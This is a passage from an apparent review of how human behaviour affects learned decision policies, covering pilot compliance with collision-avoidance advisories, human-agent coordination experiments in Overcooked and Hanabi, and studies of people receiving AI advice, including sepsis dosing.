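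Real pilots' response times vary less than those of the simulated pilots. In 79 advisories recorded on board European aircraft, the average delay was close to five seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. The standard deviation is about 5.5 seconds for simulated pilots with a 1/6 chance of responding each second. But these simulated pilots are much more likely than real ones to respond eventually, so a policy built for them is protected against long delays but not necessarily against pilots who refuse to follow the advisory.

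### When pilots ignore the advice that matters most

An accurate average compliance rate is not enough to predict risk. Suppose half of all advisories are vital and half are unnecessary, and real pilots follow 50% of the vital ones and 82% of the unnecessary ones. Their average compliance is 66%, but simulated pilots who follow each advisory with 66% probability would ignore 34% of the vital ones, while real pilots ignore 50%.

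Londner and Moss simulated almost four million encounters, in which pilots followed either all or none of the advisories in an encounter. In one version, every pilot had a 66% chance of responding. In the other, the chance depended on the encounter but still averaged 66%. The risk of near-collision was higher in the second version, by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did, because pilots tended to respond less often in encounters where a response would have helped most.

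These increases may be too large. In the simulated encounters where a pilot's response mattered most, the aircraft were typically flying level and head-on. The response rates for these encounters came from radar recordings that included routine procedures in which the pilots probably had the other aircraft in sight and could safely ignore TCAS. Recordings of dangerous encounters are too rare to settle the question.

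Pilots' compliance depends on the type of advisory, which could still affect which advice is best. Outside parallel approaches, pilots complied with 58% of advisories to climb and 69% of advisories to descend. Londner and Moss point out that a climb may look safer under a standard response model when a descent would be safer in practice, because pilots are more likely to follow an advisory to descend. In the random-pilot models, pilots are equally likely to respond to either advisory.

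### Two kinds of pilot with the same response rate

Stroeve compared TCAS with a development version of ACAS Xa, the form of ACAS X for airliners. Both aircraft in each encounter carried the same system, and the simulation included errors in measured altitude, distance and direction. Each set had 50,000 encounters, and Stroeve simulated each encounter 20 times. Without a warning, every encounter would have been a near-collision.

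Two of the simulated pilots respond to 90% of first advisories. The "stubborn" pilot then sticks to that decision for the rest of the encounter. The "reconciliating" pilot decides again at each new advisory, with a 90% chance of responding after ignoring the previous one and a 95% chance after following it. These are the remaining near-collisions per 100,000 encounters:

| Pilots | Straight paths, TCAS | Straight paths, ACAS Xa | Turns and altitude changes, TCAS | Turns and altitude changes, ACAS Xa |
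|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always respond, standard timing | 0.1 | 0 | 393 | 343 |
| Always respond, random timing | 1.8 | 0 | 463 | 489 |
| Reconciliating | 120 | 144 | 761 | 947 |
| Stubborn | 1,110 | 1,030 | 1,950 | 2,110 |

On straight paths, stubborn pilots had seven to nine times as many near-collisions as reconciliating ones, although both respond to 90% of first advisories. Most of this increase is not regret. Each stubborn pilot ignores everything 10% of the time, so both pilots do so in 1% of encounters, which accounts for 1,000 near-collisions per 100,000. No warning policy could prevent these. (Stroeve treats the two crews' decisions as independent. In reality, both might ignore the advice because they can see each other, and then keep apart by eye.)

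In encounters with both turns and altitude changes, ACAS Xa did better than TCAS when pilots responded with the standard timing, but worse when the timing and strength of their responses varied. In the sets with only turns or only altitude changes, ACAS Xa still did better under random timing. The encounters did not represent the mix in any real airspace, and Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is safer.

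Sensor noise made some of these differences larger. On straight paths, it caused almost no near-collisions when both pilots responded. But in one encounter where only one pilot responded to TCAS, different sensor errors led to different advisories, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically in one run and 53 feet in another. In the sets with altitude changes, sensor errors increased near-collisions more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Stroeve suggests the optimisation may not have consistently included such errors, which would have fitted the policy too closely to accurate readings.

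### How engineers validate the system

Standard validation studies use a simpler treatment of refusal. They simulate encounters in which both pilots respond, and then encounters in which one pilot ignores everything. For a response rate $R$, they combine the two near-collision probabilities:

$$P_R = R\,P_{\text{both respond}} + (1-R)\,P_{\text{one ignores}}$$

This formula omits encounters in which both pilots ignore the advice. Stroeve's simulations of TCAS on straight paths gave 0.1 near-collisions per 100,000 encounters when both pilots responded and 478 when only one did. At a 90% response rate, the formula gives 48, while the full simulation gave 120 with reconciliating pilots and 1,110 with stubborn ones.

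Simulating more encounters reduces random error, but not the error from unrealistic simulated pilots. EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) used encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. According to Stroeve's summary, ACAS Xa was 16–24% safer than TCAS if pilots followed the advisories and 47% safer if one pilot did not.

Katz and colleagues describe several other methods. Engineers can simulate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then correct the results for the difference. They can also use reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures and formal methods to prove properties under stated assumptions. During the development of ACAS Xa, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed performance problems and showed the designers what pilots thought of the alerts. The system then flew in ordinary operations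 across the United States for nine months. These flights led to changes in the preliminary traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

Every simulation also depends on which situations its designers include. An early version of ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but 38% more during approaches to parallel runways, because the model used to optimise it did not include such approaches. Kochenderfer and colleagues found this by replaying radar recordings and simulating these approaches separately. Londner and Moss found that pilots often ignored TCAS during these same approaches.

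### What simulated pilots cannot show

The simulated pilots in these studies ignore advisories at random or according to a few recorded features of the encounter, while real pilots may have a reason. In the survey that Stroeve cites, 45% of the reasons pilots gave for not following an advisory were that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. Radar does not record what a pilot can see, so a model based on radar data cannot distinguish a well-informed refusal from a dangerous one.

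Pilots may also respond differently to the new policy. The compliance data come from TCAS, which often warns pilots when they are safely separated. ACAS X gives fewer unnecessary alerts, so pilots might trust it more. But when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X sometimes waits until it is clearer which will end up higher. TCAS does not do this, and some pilots may find the delay hard to understand. A simulated pilot, like the simulated users that developers use to test conversational systems, has only the reactions its designers gave it.

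Trials with real pilots can reveal such reactions, but advisories are rare. Stroeve cites an estimate of one per 7,259 flight hours in core European airspace. At that rate, an aircraft flown ten hours a day for nine months would receive 0.4 advisories on average. Most evidence about how pilots respond to ACAS Xa will therefore have to come from monitoring after airlines adopt it, which is possible because both systems broadcast a record of every advisory.

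## Laboratory experiments with people as partners of a trained agent

Trials with pilots yield few collision advisories because the advisories are rare. In a computer game, by contrast, a person and a trained agent can make hundreds of decisions together in a few minutes. In most experiments with such games, the two players are partners who act at the same time and receive the same reward.

### Why a partner's mistake costs more than an opponent's

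As the two small games of Carroll and colleagues showed, a person's mistake helps an agent that is their opponent and hurts one that is their partner. The reason applies to other games too. Let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's reward when it chooses $a$ and the person chooses $b$. An agent that assumes perfect play expects

$$\max_a \min_b u(a,b) \quad\text{from an opponent, and}\quad \max_a \max_b u(a,b) \quad\text{from a partner.}$$

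In the competitive game, the agent expects the opponent's most harmful reply, so human error can raise the agent's score above what it expected but cannot lower it. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the partner's most helpful reply, so human error can lower both players' score below what it expected but cannot raise it. An agent that beats people can still have regret, because it may pass up moves that work only against players who make mistakes.

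### The first Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share one of five small kitchens on a grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns both players 20 points. In Cramped Room the players easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they have to travel round the same loop. Asymmetric Advantages puts each player closer to different equipment. In Forced Coordination neither player can make a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit the best plan is to pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them round it.

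To build a human model, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing online. They dropped incomplete games and those that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split these games into two halves and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. One model served as a training partner, and the other simulated people in the tests. The models sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other, so a fixed rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

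One agent trained by self-play, and another trained in a population of three agents that played with each other. A third, "human-aware" agent trained with the first human model. In most kitchens it had to start with self-play, because otherwise it let the human model earn the points and never learned to cook well.

With the second human model as partner, the self-play and population agents struggled to match even a plain clone of human play, while the human-aware agent did much better. The "gold standard" agent trained with the test partner itself. The self-play agents' shortfall from its score is a lower bound on their regret, since the gold standard is also a trained agent and may not be optimal. The human-aware agent's score divides this shortfall into two parts. Its lead over the self-play agents is the part that even a crude human model recovers, and the rest remains because its human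 model differed from the test partner. The results of a planning program also depended heavily on the human model. It did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but with the other clone it got stuck in loops and scored far less.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, some because the person did nothing or the recording was too short, and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would break. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Those games are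 relevant because people who use a real system may also test its limits.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually went round in one fixed direction for each part of the task and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

### Varied artificial partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) avoids the expense of recording people by replacing the human model with artificial partners. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting points so that they can develop different habits. It keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each, for a total of 96 partners, and then trains a new agent with all of them. The partners no longer learn, so the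 new agent has to adapt to them.

Training with less skilled partners was essential to Fictitious Co-Play, because an agent trained only with experts relies on help that a beginner does not give. With a cloned human model, Fictitious Co-Play agents and their partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agents had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6 soups, compared with 1.0.

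In a study with 114 people, each of whom played with every type of agent, Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher than self-play and than agents trained with a cloned human model, and the participants also preferred it. This was a weak test of training with human data because the clones were trained on only five recorded games per kitchen, and half of that data went to the model used for testing.

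Training partners that all maximise the same reward can also leave out some of the ways people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, so every artificial partner makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. The paper proposes adding training partners with preferences that the game's score does not reward.

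*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trains partners to work badly with each other, so that they cover more of the ways people might play. In its user study, only this method scored higher with participants than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model of partners on artificial players, then adjusts it with a small number of human games.

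### Unfamiliar states or conflicting habits

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result, that a cloned model might help only because it behaves more erratically than a self-play partner and so leads the agent into more situations. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that meeting too few situations in training accounts for much of the loss between artificial players.

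The researchers trained ten self-play agents separately and then paired them with each other, a setup called cross-play. They then repeated the training, but started each episode from a state recorded in games between different agents. Each agent still practised only with copies of itself, so it could not learn the others' habits.

| Kitchen | Standard training: own copy | Standard training: other agents | Wider starting states: own copy | Wider starting states: other agents |
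|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The gap nearly disappeared in Forced Coordination, but a gap of 71 remained in Coordination Ring, where two agents can still prefer opposite directions. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game mainly measures how well agents handle unfamiliar states and is unsuitable as a test of coordination.

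The experiment involved no people, and the recorded states came from games with the same agents that later served as test partners, so a person could still lead an agent into a state unlike those recorded. But the result changes how to interpret the human studies, because an agent that scores well with people in Overcooked may have learned to handle unusual situations without learning anything about people. This could help developers who only want a higher score, since varied states are easier to produce than models of human behaviour.

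### Training across many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, hoping it would need more general habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did this with a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The agent practises only with a copy of itself, but a rule such as "always go clockwise" does not work in every kitchen.

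The first test was a simple game in which two players must go to different target squares. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play coped with new partners but failed when the targets moved. The cross-environment agent scored 0.931 with new partners on a map it had never seen, about 2.5% below the best possible score of 0.955. In Overcooked with people, cross-environment agents scored higher than agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen and received the best participant ratings of all the methods.

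Training across environments does not always prevent an agent from learning habits that work only with its training partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a foraging game in which both players must go to the same target. When both the partner and the target positions were new, an agent trained with varied environments but not varied partners scored about half as much as one trained with both. To make the combined training work, they also had the agent predict the next state, which requires anticipating its partner's actions.

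They then tested the combined method with 73 people recruited online. Each person was assigned one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and played one 200-step game with each of six types of agent, in random order. The combined method scored significantly higher than the other five in both kitchens. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

The combined agent and the cross-environment agent had not trained in either kitchen. The other four types had trained in the same kitchen where they were tested, which makes the result more impressive. On 100 further new kitchens, this time with artificial partners, the agents that had trained in a single kitchen failed. The "unseen" kitchens still had familiar shapes, however, because Jha and colleagues' generator takes its walls from the five original kitchens and varies the equipment and the orientation.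 The recipe and the rules were also the same.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get variety without changing the kitchen. They penalise training partners for entering certain states, so that the partners find other sensible ways to do the task. Their comparison includes several of the earlier remedies:

| Method | Counter Circuit: own copy | Counter Circuit: other agents | Forced Coordination: own copy | Forced Coordination: other agents |
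|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 | 32 | 200 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 | 107 | 128 | 140 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 87 | 83 | 38 | 43 |
| Cross-environment training | 82 | 52 | 112 | 81 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 193 | 160 |

The maximum-entropy population, which rewards partners for being unpredictable, has almost no gap in Forced Coordination, but only because it scores badly with everyone. State blocking has a larger gap but performs far better. Self-play agents in Forced Coordination fell from 200 to 10 in this table, but only from 199 to 138 in Gessler and colleagues' results for nominally the same method, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the details of training.

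Forty people then played 60-second games with the agents. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. Kang and colleagues tuned the settings of state blocking separately for each environment but used the published versions of the other methods, which may have given state blocking an advantage.

### When the players know different things

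Both Overcooked players see the whole kitchen. In the card game Hanabi, each player sees the others' cards but not their own, and has to work out what to play from limited hints. The best possible score is 25, and three mistakes reduce a team's score to zero. Players' habits in Hanabi include how they give and interpret hints, so the same hint can mean different things to different groups.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial partners from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on a website for Hanabi players. Clones trained only to imitate the players were brittle, and teams of three scored zero in 66–76% of games. They improved the clones with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from the cloned behaviour, after which fewer than 0.5% of games ended in zero. The improved two-player partners still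 predicted 63% of human moves, three to eight percentage points fewer than the clones.

Developers get only 1,858 of the two-player games for training, and the test partners stay hidden on a server. These are average scores over 1,000 two-player games:

| Agent | Human games used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a clone of people, full data | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning | 0 | 21.04 |
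| Trained with a clone of people, limited data | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0 | 14.01 |
| Self-play | 0 | 10.16 |
| Clone of people, limited data | 1,858 | 2.12 |

The agent in the first row serves as a gold standard, so self-play's regret with these partners is at least 12.4 points. Off-belief learning, which discourages agents from inventing private codes, removes most of that regret without any human data. Fictitious Co-Play did worse than training with a clone, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found in Overcooked. This may be because varied artificial partners cover most of the ways to walk round a kitchen but not the particular meanings that people give to hints.

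The test favours agents that learn one community's habits, because all the recorded players followed the same family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues leave the comparison with live human players to future work, so the scores measure an agent's regret when it plays with imitations of people.

Similar difficulties arise in Gessler and colleagues' new version of Overcooked. In some kitchens, only one player can see which recipe to cook, and a wrong dish loses points. In one of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with other agents. Wider starting states, which had closed much of the gap in the original game, raised the score with other agents only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play raised it to 46.

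### Adapting during play

Some of these kitchens have no good fixed convention, so the players have to work one out as they go. A frozen policy can in principle do this if its input includes the history of play. Zhang and colleagues found signs of such adaptation in their agent. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled enough to add the last onion, but carried it to a fuller pot if the partner was a beginner. The agent's internal estimate of a human partner's skill also loosely matched the person's reported experience.

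More general methods have done badly. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to choose actions from a long record of play. The partners kept the same policy, which should have made them easier to learn. Both methods often scored lower than random play with new partners or in new kitchens, and they did not improve as the record grew. Random play is a stronger baseline here than it sounds, because it rarely delivers a dish and so rarely incurs the penalty for a wrong one. The lack of improvement is therefore stronger evidence than the low scores that the agents did not adapt.

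### High scores without cooperation

A team can also score well because the person works around the agent. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) counted useful hand-overs, in which one player's action makes the other's next action possible and the item ends up in a delivered soup. In their final study, 31 participants from one university played with four types of agent trained with varied partners.

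In Forced Coordination, the team's score and the number of useful hand-overs were closely correlated (r = 0.81), mostly because each soup there needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter. For every type of agent, the averages work out to almost exactly four hand-overs per 20 points, the value of one soup. In Counter Circuit, where each player can work alone, the correlation was only 0.19. The best-scoring type of agent there averaged 76 points with people, or nearly four soups, but fewer than two useful hand-overs per game.

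In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to take up 70–98% of the hand-overs that people started, compared with 37–41% in Forced Coordination. The first range may exaggerate the problem, because a person who puts an onion down to free their hands also counts as starting a hand-over. In a clearer test, a scripted partner put onions on the counter for the agent to collect, and two of the four types of agent never used one and scored zero.

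An agent can cooperate little without incurring regret. When Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for hand-overs to the training reward, agents cooperated more but their task scores stayed about the same. Low cooperation therefore lost little if only soup matters, but if people also mind having their help ignored, the original reward omitted something they care about.

### People adapt to the agent

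Carroll and colleagues suggest that self-play agents did less badly with people than with the human model because people learn. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent always carried soup along the same path, even if someone was standing in the way. Participants noticed this and moved aside. A cloned human model never learns, so an inflexible but predictable agent does worse with it than with people. An agent trained with such a model also cannot learn to take advantage of a partner who adapts.

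The ranking of two agents can therefore depend on how long people play. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person scores 60 in the first game with a stubborn agent, 80 in the second and 95 in each game after that. With a flexible agent, the person scores 85 in every game. After one game the flexible agent is 25 points ahead, but over six games the stubborn agent has the higher average, at 86.7. Zhang and colleagues' participants played only one short game with each type of agent, which favours agents that work well immediately. In Carroll and colleagues' study, people played five games with the same type of agent, though in a different kitchen each time.

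When every participant plays with every agent, people may also carry habits from one partner to the next. Randomizing the order spreads this effect evenly but does not remove it. Many researchers avoid the problem by doing part of the work without real people. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) uses simulated players to test its method for modelling people, partly because real people adapt to the agent to different degrees. Simulation makes it easier to see why a method works, but leaves open whether the benefit lasts once people start to adapt.

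### What short games with paid participants cannot show

These experiments isolate the human cause of the loss in performance well, because the game follows the same rules in training and in the test, and only lag in the browser could make the software behave differently. For the same reason, they do not show how people and unreliable software affect a policy together.

Laboratory sessions are too short to show slow changes in participants. Zhang and colleagues' participants typically finished in 34 minutes, which is enough time to learn where an agent will walk but not to become dependent on it, lose a skill or stop paying attention. Participants are also mostly beginners. In Biswas and colleagues' study, 64% of recruits had no experience of the game. An agent that helps beginners may get in the way of someone who has done the job for years.

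A failed soup has no consequences for the player outside the game, so people may take more risks than they would at work, or put up with a partner they would otherwise refuse to use. Everyone also knows the score they are meant to maximise, which removes most disagreements about the goal. A player can avoid or work around a bad partner but cannot veto its actions, whereas a doctor who receives bad advice can reject it.

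## Laboratory experiments with people who receive learned advice

People can misuse advice by rejecting it when it is good (under-reliance) or accepting it when it is bad (over-reliance). An adherence level does not distinguish between these errors. Both doctors in the earlier example followed 80% of the advice, but only one rejected exactly the bad recommendations.

### Learning when to give advice

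Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, trained a policy to choose what kind of help to give. Participants had to pick the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible. A simulated AI had a suggestion for each question, which the researchers made wrong about a quarter of the time. The policy could show the suggestion with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer a button that revealed both, or give no help.

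The state had five parts:

- whether the participant scored high or low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking
- which of four concepts decided the question (intensity, goal, safety or medical condition)
- whether the AI's suggestion was right
- how well the participant had done so far on that concept
- how well the participant had done on three opening questions without help

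This gives 64 states. The reward was

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d$$

where $p$ is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly and $d$ is 1 if they later answer a question on the same concept correctly without help. The accuracy policy used $\lambda = 0$ and a discount factor of 0, so it considered only the current answer. The learning policy used $\lambda = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99.

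The training data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions with randomly chosen types of help. The data therefore show how people respond to the help, which a log of unaided work would not. But there are only 3,408 decisions for 256 combinations of state and action, or about 13 each. An average of 13 answers has a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points, so the policy could easily have chosen the wrong help in some states.

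Buçinca and colleagues then froze the policies and tested them on new participants, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. These are the percentages of correct answers while help was available:

| Type of help | Experiment 1: high need for cognition | Experiment 1: low | Experiment 2: high | Experiment 2: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75 | 70 | 75 | 77 |
| Policy for accuracy and learning | – | – | 72 | 73 |
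| Learning policy | 66 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Always suggestion and explanation | 67 | 65 | 69 | 67 |
| Always explanation only | – | – | 69 | 70 |
| Random help | – | – | 68 | 68 |

The accuracy policy beat always making a suggestion by 5 to 10 points, and the difference was significant in all four groups. Always making a suggestion therefore had a regret of at least that much.

Most of the gain probably came from hiding bad advice. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition were right 59% of the time without help. Participants who saw a wrong suggestion with its explanation were right only 37% of the time. The AI was wrong on 29% of the questions, so hiding the wrong suggestions would add about 6 percentage points (0.29 × 22), close to the observed gains of 5 and 8 points.

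This depends on the policy knowing when the AI is wrong. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, says the system accounts for how confident the AI is, but in the experiments the policy's input included whether the AI was actually right. A program with that information could score 100% by choosing the other set of exercises whenever the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this input is unrealistic. It also weakens their finding that some groups did better than both unaided people and the AI alone (75% against the AI's 71% in one case, and 77% against 73% in another), because the AI alone did not have the information about its own mistakes. With a real confidence estimate, a policy would show some bad suggestions and hide some good ones.

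The results for learning were weaker. In the first experiment, participants with a low need for cognition later scored 66% without help after using the learning policy and 56% after using the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). But those who had always received suggestions scored 64%, not significantly different from the learning policy's result. Participants with a high need for cognition scored 61–63% whatever help they had received. In the second experiment, the learning policy had no significant advantage for either group. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had only 15 practice questions instead of 21. But the second experiment also had more test questions, so it should have measured learning more precisely.

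In the second experiment, participants with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations without suggestions than from suggestions with explanations (66% against 58%), but they also over-relied on the AI significantly more. They may have thought about the explanations and still found misleading ones convincing.

Each question concerned a different fictional person, so a wrong answer did not make the next question harder. The accuracy policy also had a discount factor of 0, so the main result is about a series of one-off decisions.

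### Short tips from a trained policy

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, used a task in which early decisions do affect later ones. Participants managed a virtual kitchen and had to produce four burgers as quickly as possible. They assigned chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who worked at different speeds. The best plan takes 20 time steps with all three workers and 34 if the chef is absent.

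The researchers first recorded 355 people playing without advice and trained a policy to play optimally. They then searched for the one simple rule that would most improve the recorded decisions:

$$\hat\rho = \arg\max_{\rho}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q^*\big(s_{i,t},\, \rho(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of recorded games, $T$ is the number of steps, and $Q^*$ is the value of an action when the best possible play follows it. The rule $\rho$ replaces the recorded action wherever the tip applies and keeps it elsewhere. The method assumes that people adopt the tip and that doing so does not much change which states they reach.

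Each new participant received either this tip, one that earlier players had recommended, one from a simpler algorithm, or no tip. The simpler algorithm looked for actions that the optimal policy often took and people did not, without accounting for how much each action mattered.

In one experiment, 1,317 people played three rounds with a full staff. Those who received the main algorithm's tip, "chef should never plate", finished the last round in 22.5 steps on average, and 35% of them found an optimal plan, compared with 24–29% in the other groups. Another 1,011 people played two rounds with a full staff and then four without the chef. Those told that the server should cook twice averaged 37.1 steps in the last round, and 19% of them played optimally, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group. People without a tip needed four rounds in the understaffed kitchen to play as well as people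 with this tip did after one.

The simpler algorithm's tip for the understaffed kitchen was that the sous-chef should plate twice. This is part of the optimal plan, but people who received the tip did worse than people who received none, apparently because they could not work out how to adjust the rest of their plan. This is an experimental case of the problem in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example, where a correct action leads to a state that the person handles badly.

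The tip from earlier players, that the server should cook once, was wrong but more popular. Participants did not know where any tip came from, so the difference in popularity must come from the tips' content. After the chef left, giving the slow server more cooking seemed unreasonable. But compliance with the main algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds, and people who received it also discovered parts of the optimal plan that were not in the tip. The formula for the effective policy leaves out this benefit because it assumes that people's own decisions stay the same.

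Getting more people to follow the tip did not help much, so high compliance is weak evidence that a decision aid is working. In a follow-up with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues paid some participants to follow the tip during the first two rounds without the chef. In the last round, after the payments had stopped, compliance was still 18% higher than with the tip alone, but these participants finished only 0.4 steps sooner. Combining payment with a message that successful players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13% and saved 0.01 steps.

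The kitchen was deterministic, so a player could learn a lot from one attempt. In a random environment, good advice sometimes leads to a bad result, so people might give up on a counterintuitive tip before they see its value.

### Doctors who receive advice about sepsis

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, repeatedly have to decide how much fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. Researchers used the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients to train a policy called the AI Clinician to recommend these doses.

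*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how this advice affects prescriptions. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for 16 patients on a computer. For some patients they had no extra information, and for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation.

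| Information | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

These are absolute differences from the doses that doctors gave without extra information, so chance alone would make them greater than zero. The changes were significant when doctors saw either kind of AI advice, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation, a list of the patient data that mattered most to the AI, did not make the advice more influential. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the advice, which is a reason to measure decisions rather than rely on questionnaires.

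Prescriptions varied more between doctors when the recommended dose was above the usual one, and less when it was below. A simulated doctor who followed every recommendation to the same degree would not show this difference. Nagendran and colleagues measured how much the advice changed doctors' prescriptions, but did not measure whether it improved them, because there is no agreed best dose for comparison.

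A later experiment included clearly dangerous advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing a nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients and chose doses before seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations, and two of the six were far too high or too low. In a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors' ratings matched the intended safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

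The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where they asked for senior help. When the nurse tried to talk them out of their decision, they changed the dose only 5% of the time. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe but did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often, so they seem to have recognised the danger from what they already knew.

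The experiment made bad advice easier to reject than it might be in practice. The doctors had already committed to a dose of their own, they had no time pressure, and the errors were extreme. A tired doctor who sees the recommendation first might accept more bad advice.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* used advice from a real AI system. In the records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who received direct recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although the recommended treatment was optimal only 31.8% of the time. In at least 24.5% of decisions, they must therefore have chosen the optimal treatment when the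 system recommended a different one.

Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did worse, choosing the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time. The researchers think a weak but direct recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. These figures compare kinds of advice with each other and with the AI, so they do not show whether physicians would have done better with no advice.

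People are less likely to notice a bias that becomes visible only across many cases than a single recommendation that looks wrong by itself, such as a dangerous dose. In *Just Following AI Orders* (2022), participants decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions showed no racial bias without advice, but when a biased algorithm made recommendations, both clinicians and non-experts sent the police more often to emergencies involving African Americans. Sending the police to any one of these emergencies may have seemed reasonable.

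### Both mistakes in a series of decisions

Small error rates add up over repeated decisions. Suppose an aid recommends a dose every hour for a day and one recommendation in twenty is unsafe. If each decision is independent and no doctor checks the recommendations, the chance of at least one unsafe dose is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. If a doctor stops 83% of unsafe recommendations, as in Festor and colleagues' experiment, the chance is still 19%.

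The same doctor would also stop 29% of the safe recommendations, or six or seven a day. The chance that all the safe recommendations in a day take effect is less than 1 in 2,000. If the policy plans a course of treatment assuming that every dose will be given, the patient will almost never receive that course.

Each mistake can also make the other more harmful. Rejecting good advice can leave a patient in a condition that was rare in the training data, where the policy is more likely to recommend something bad. Accepting bad advice can do damage that later good advice cannot undo, and a doctor who notices the damage may start to reject good advice too. Experiments with unrelated cases cannot measure these effects because each decision is about a new case.

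### Whether people make a policy worse or better

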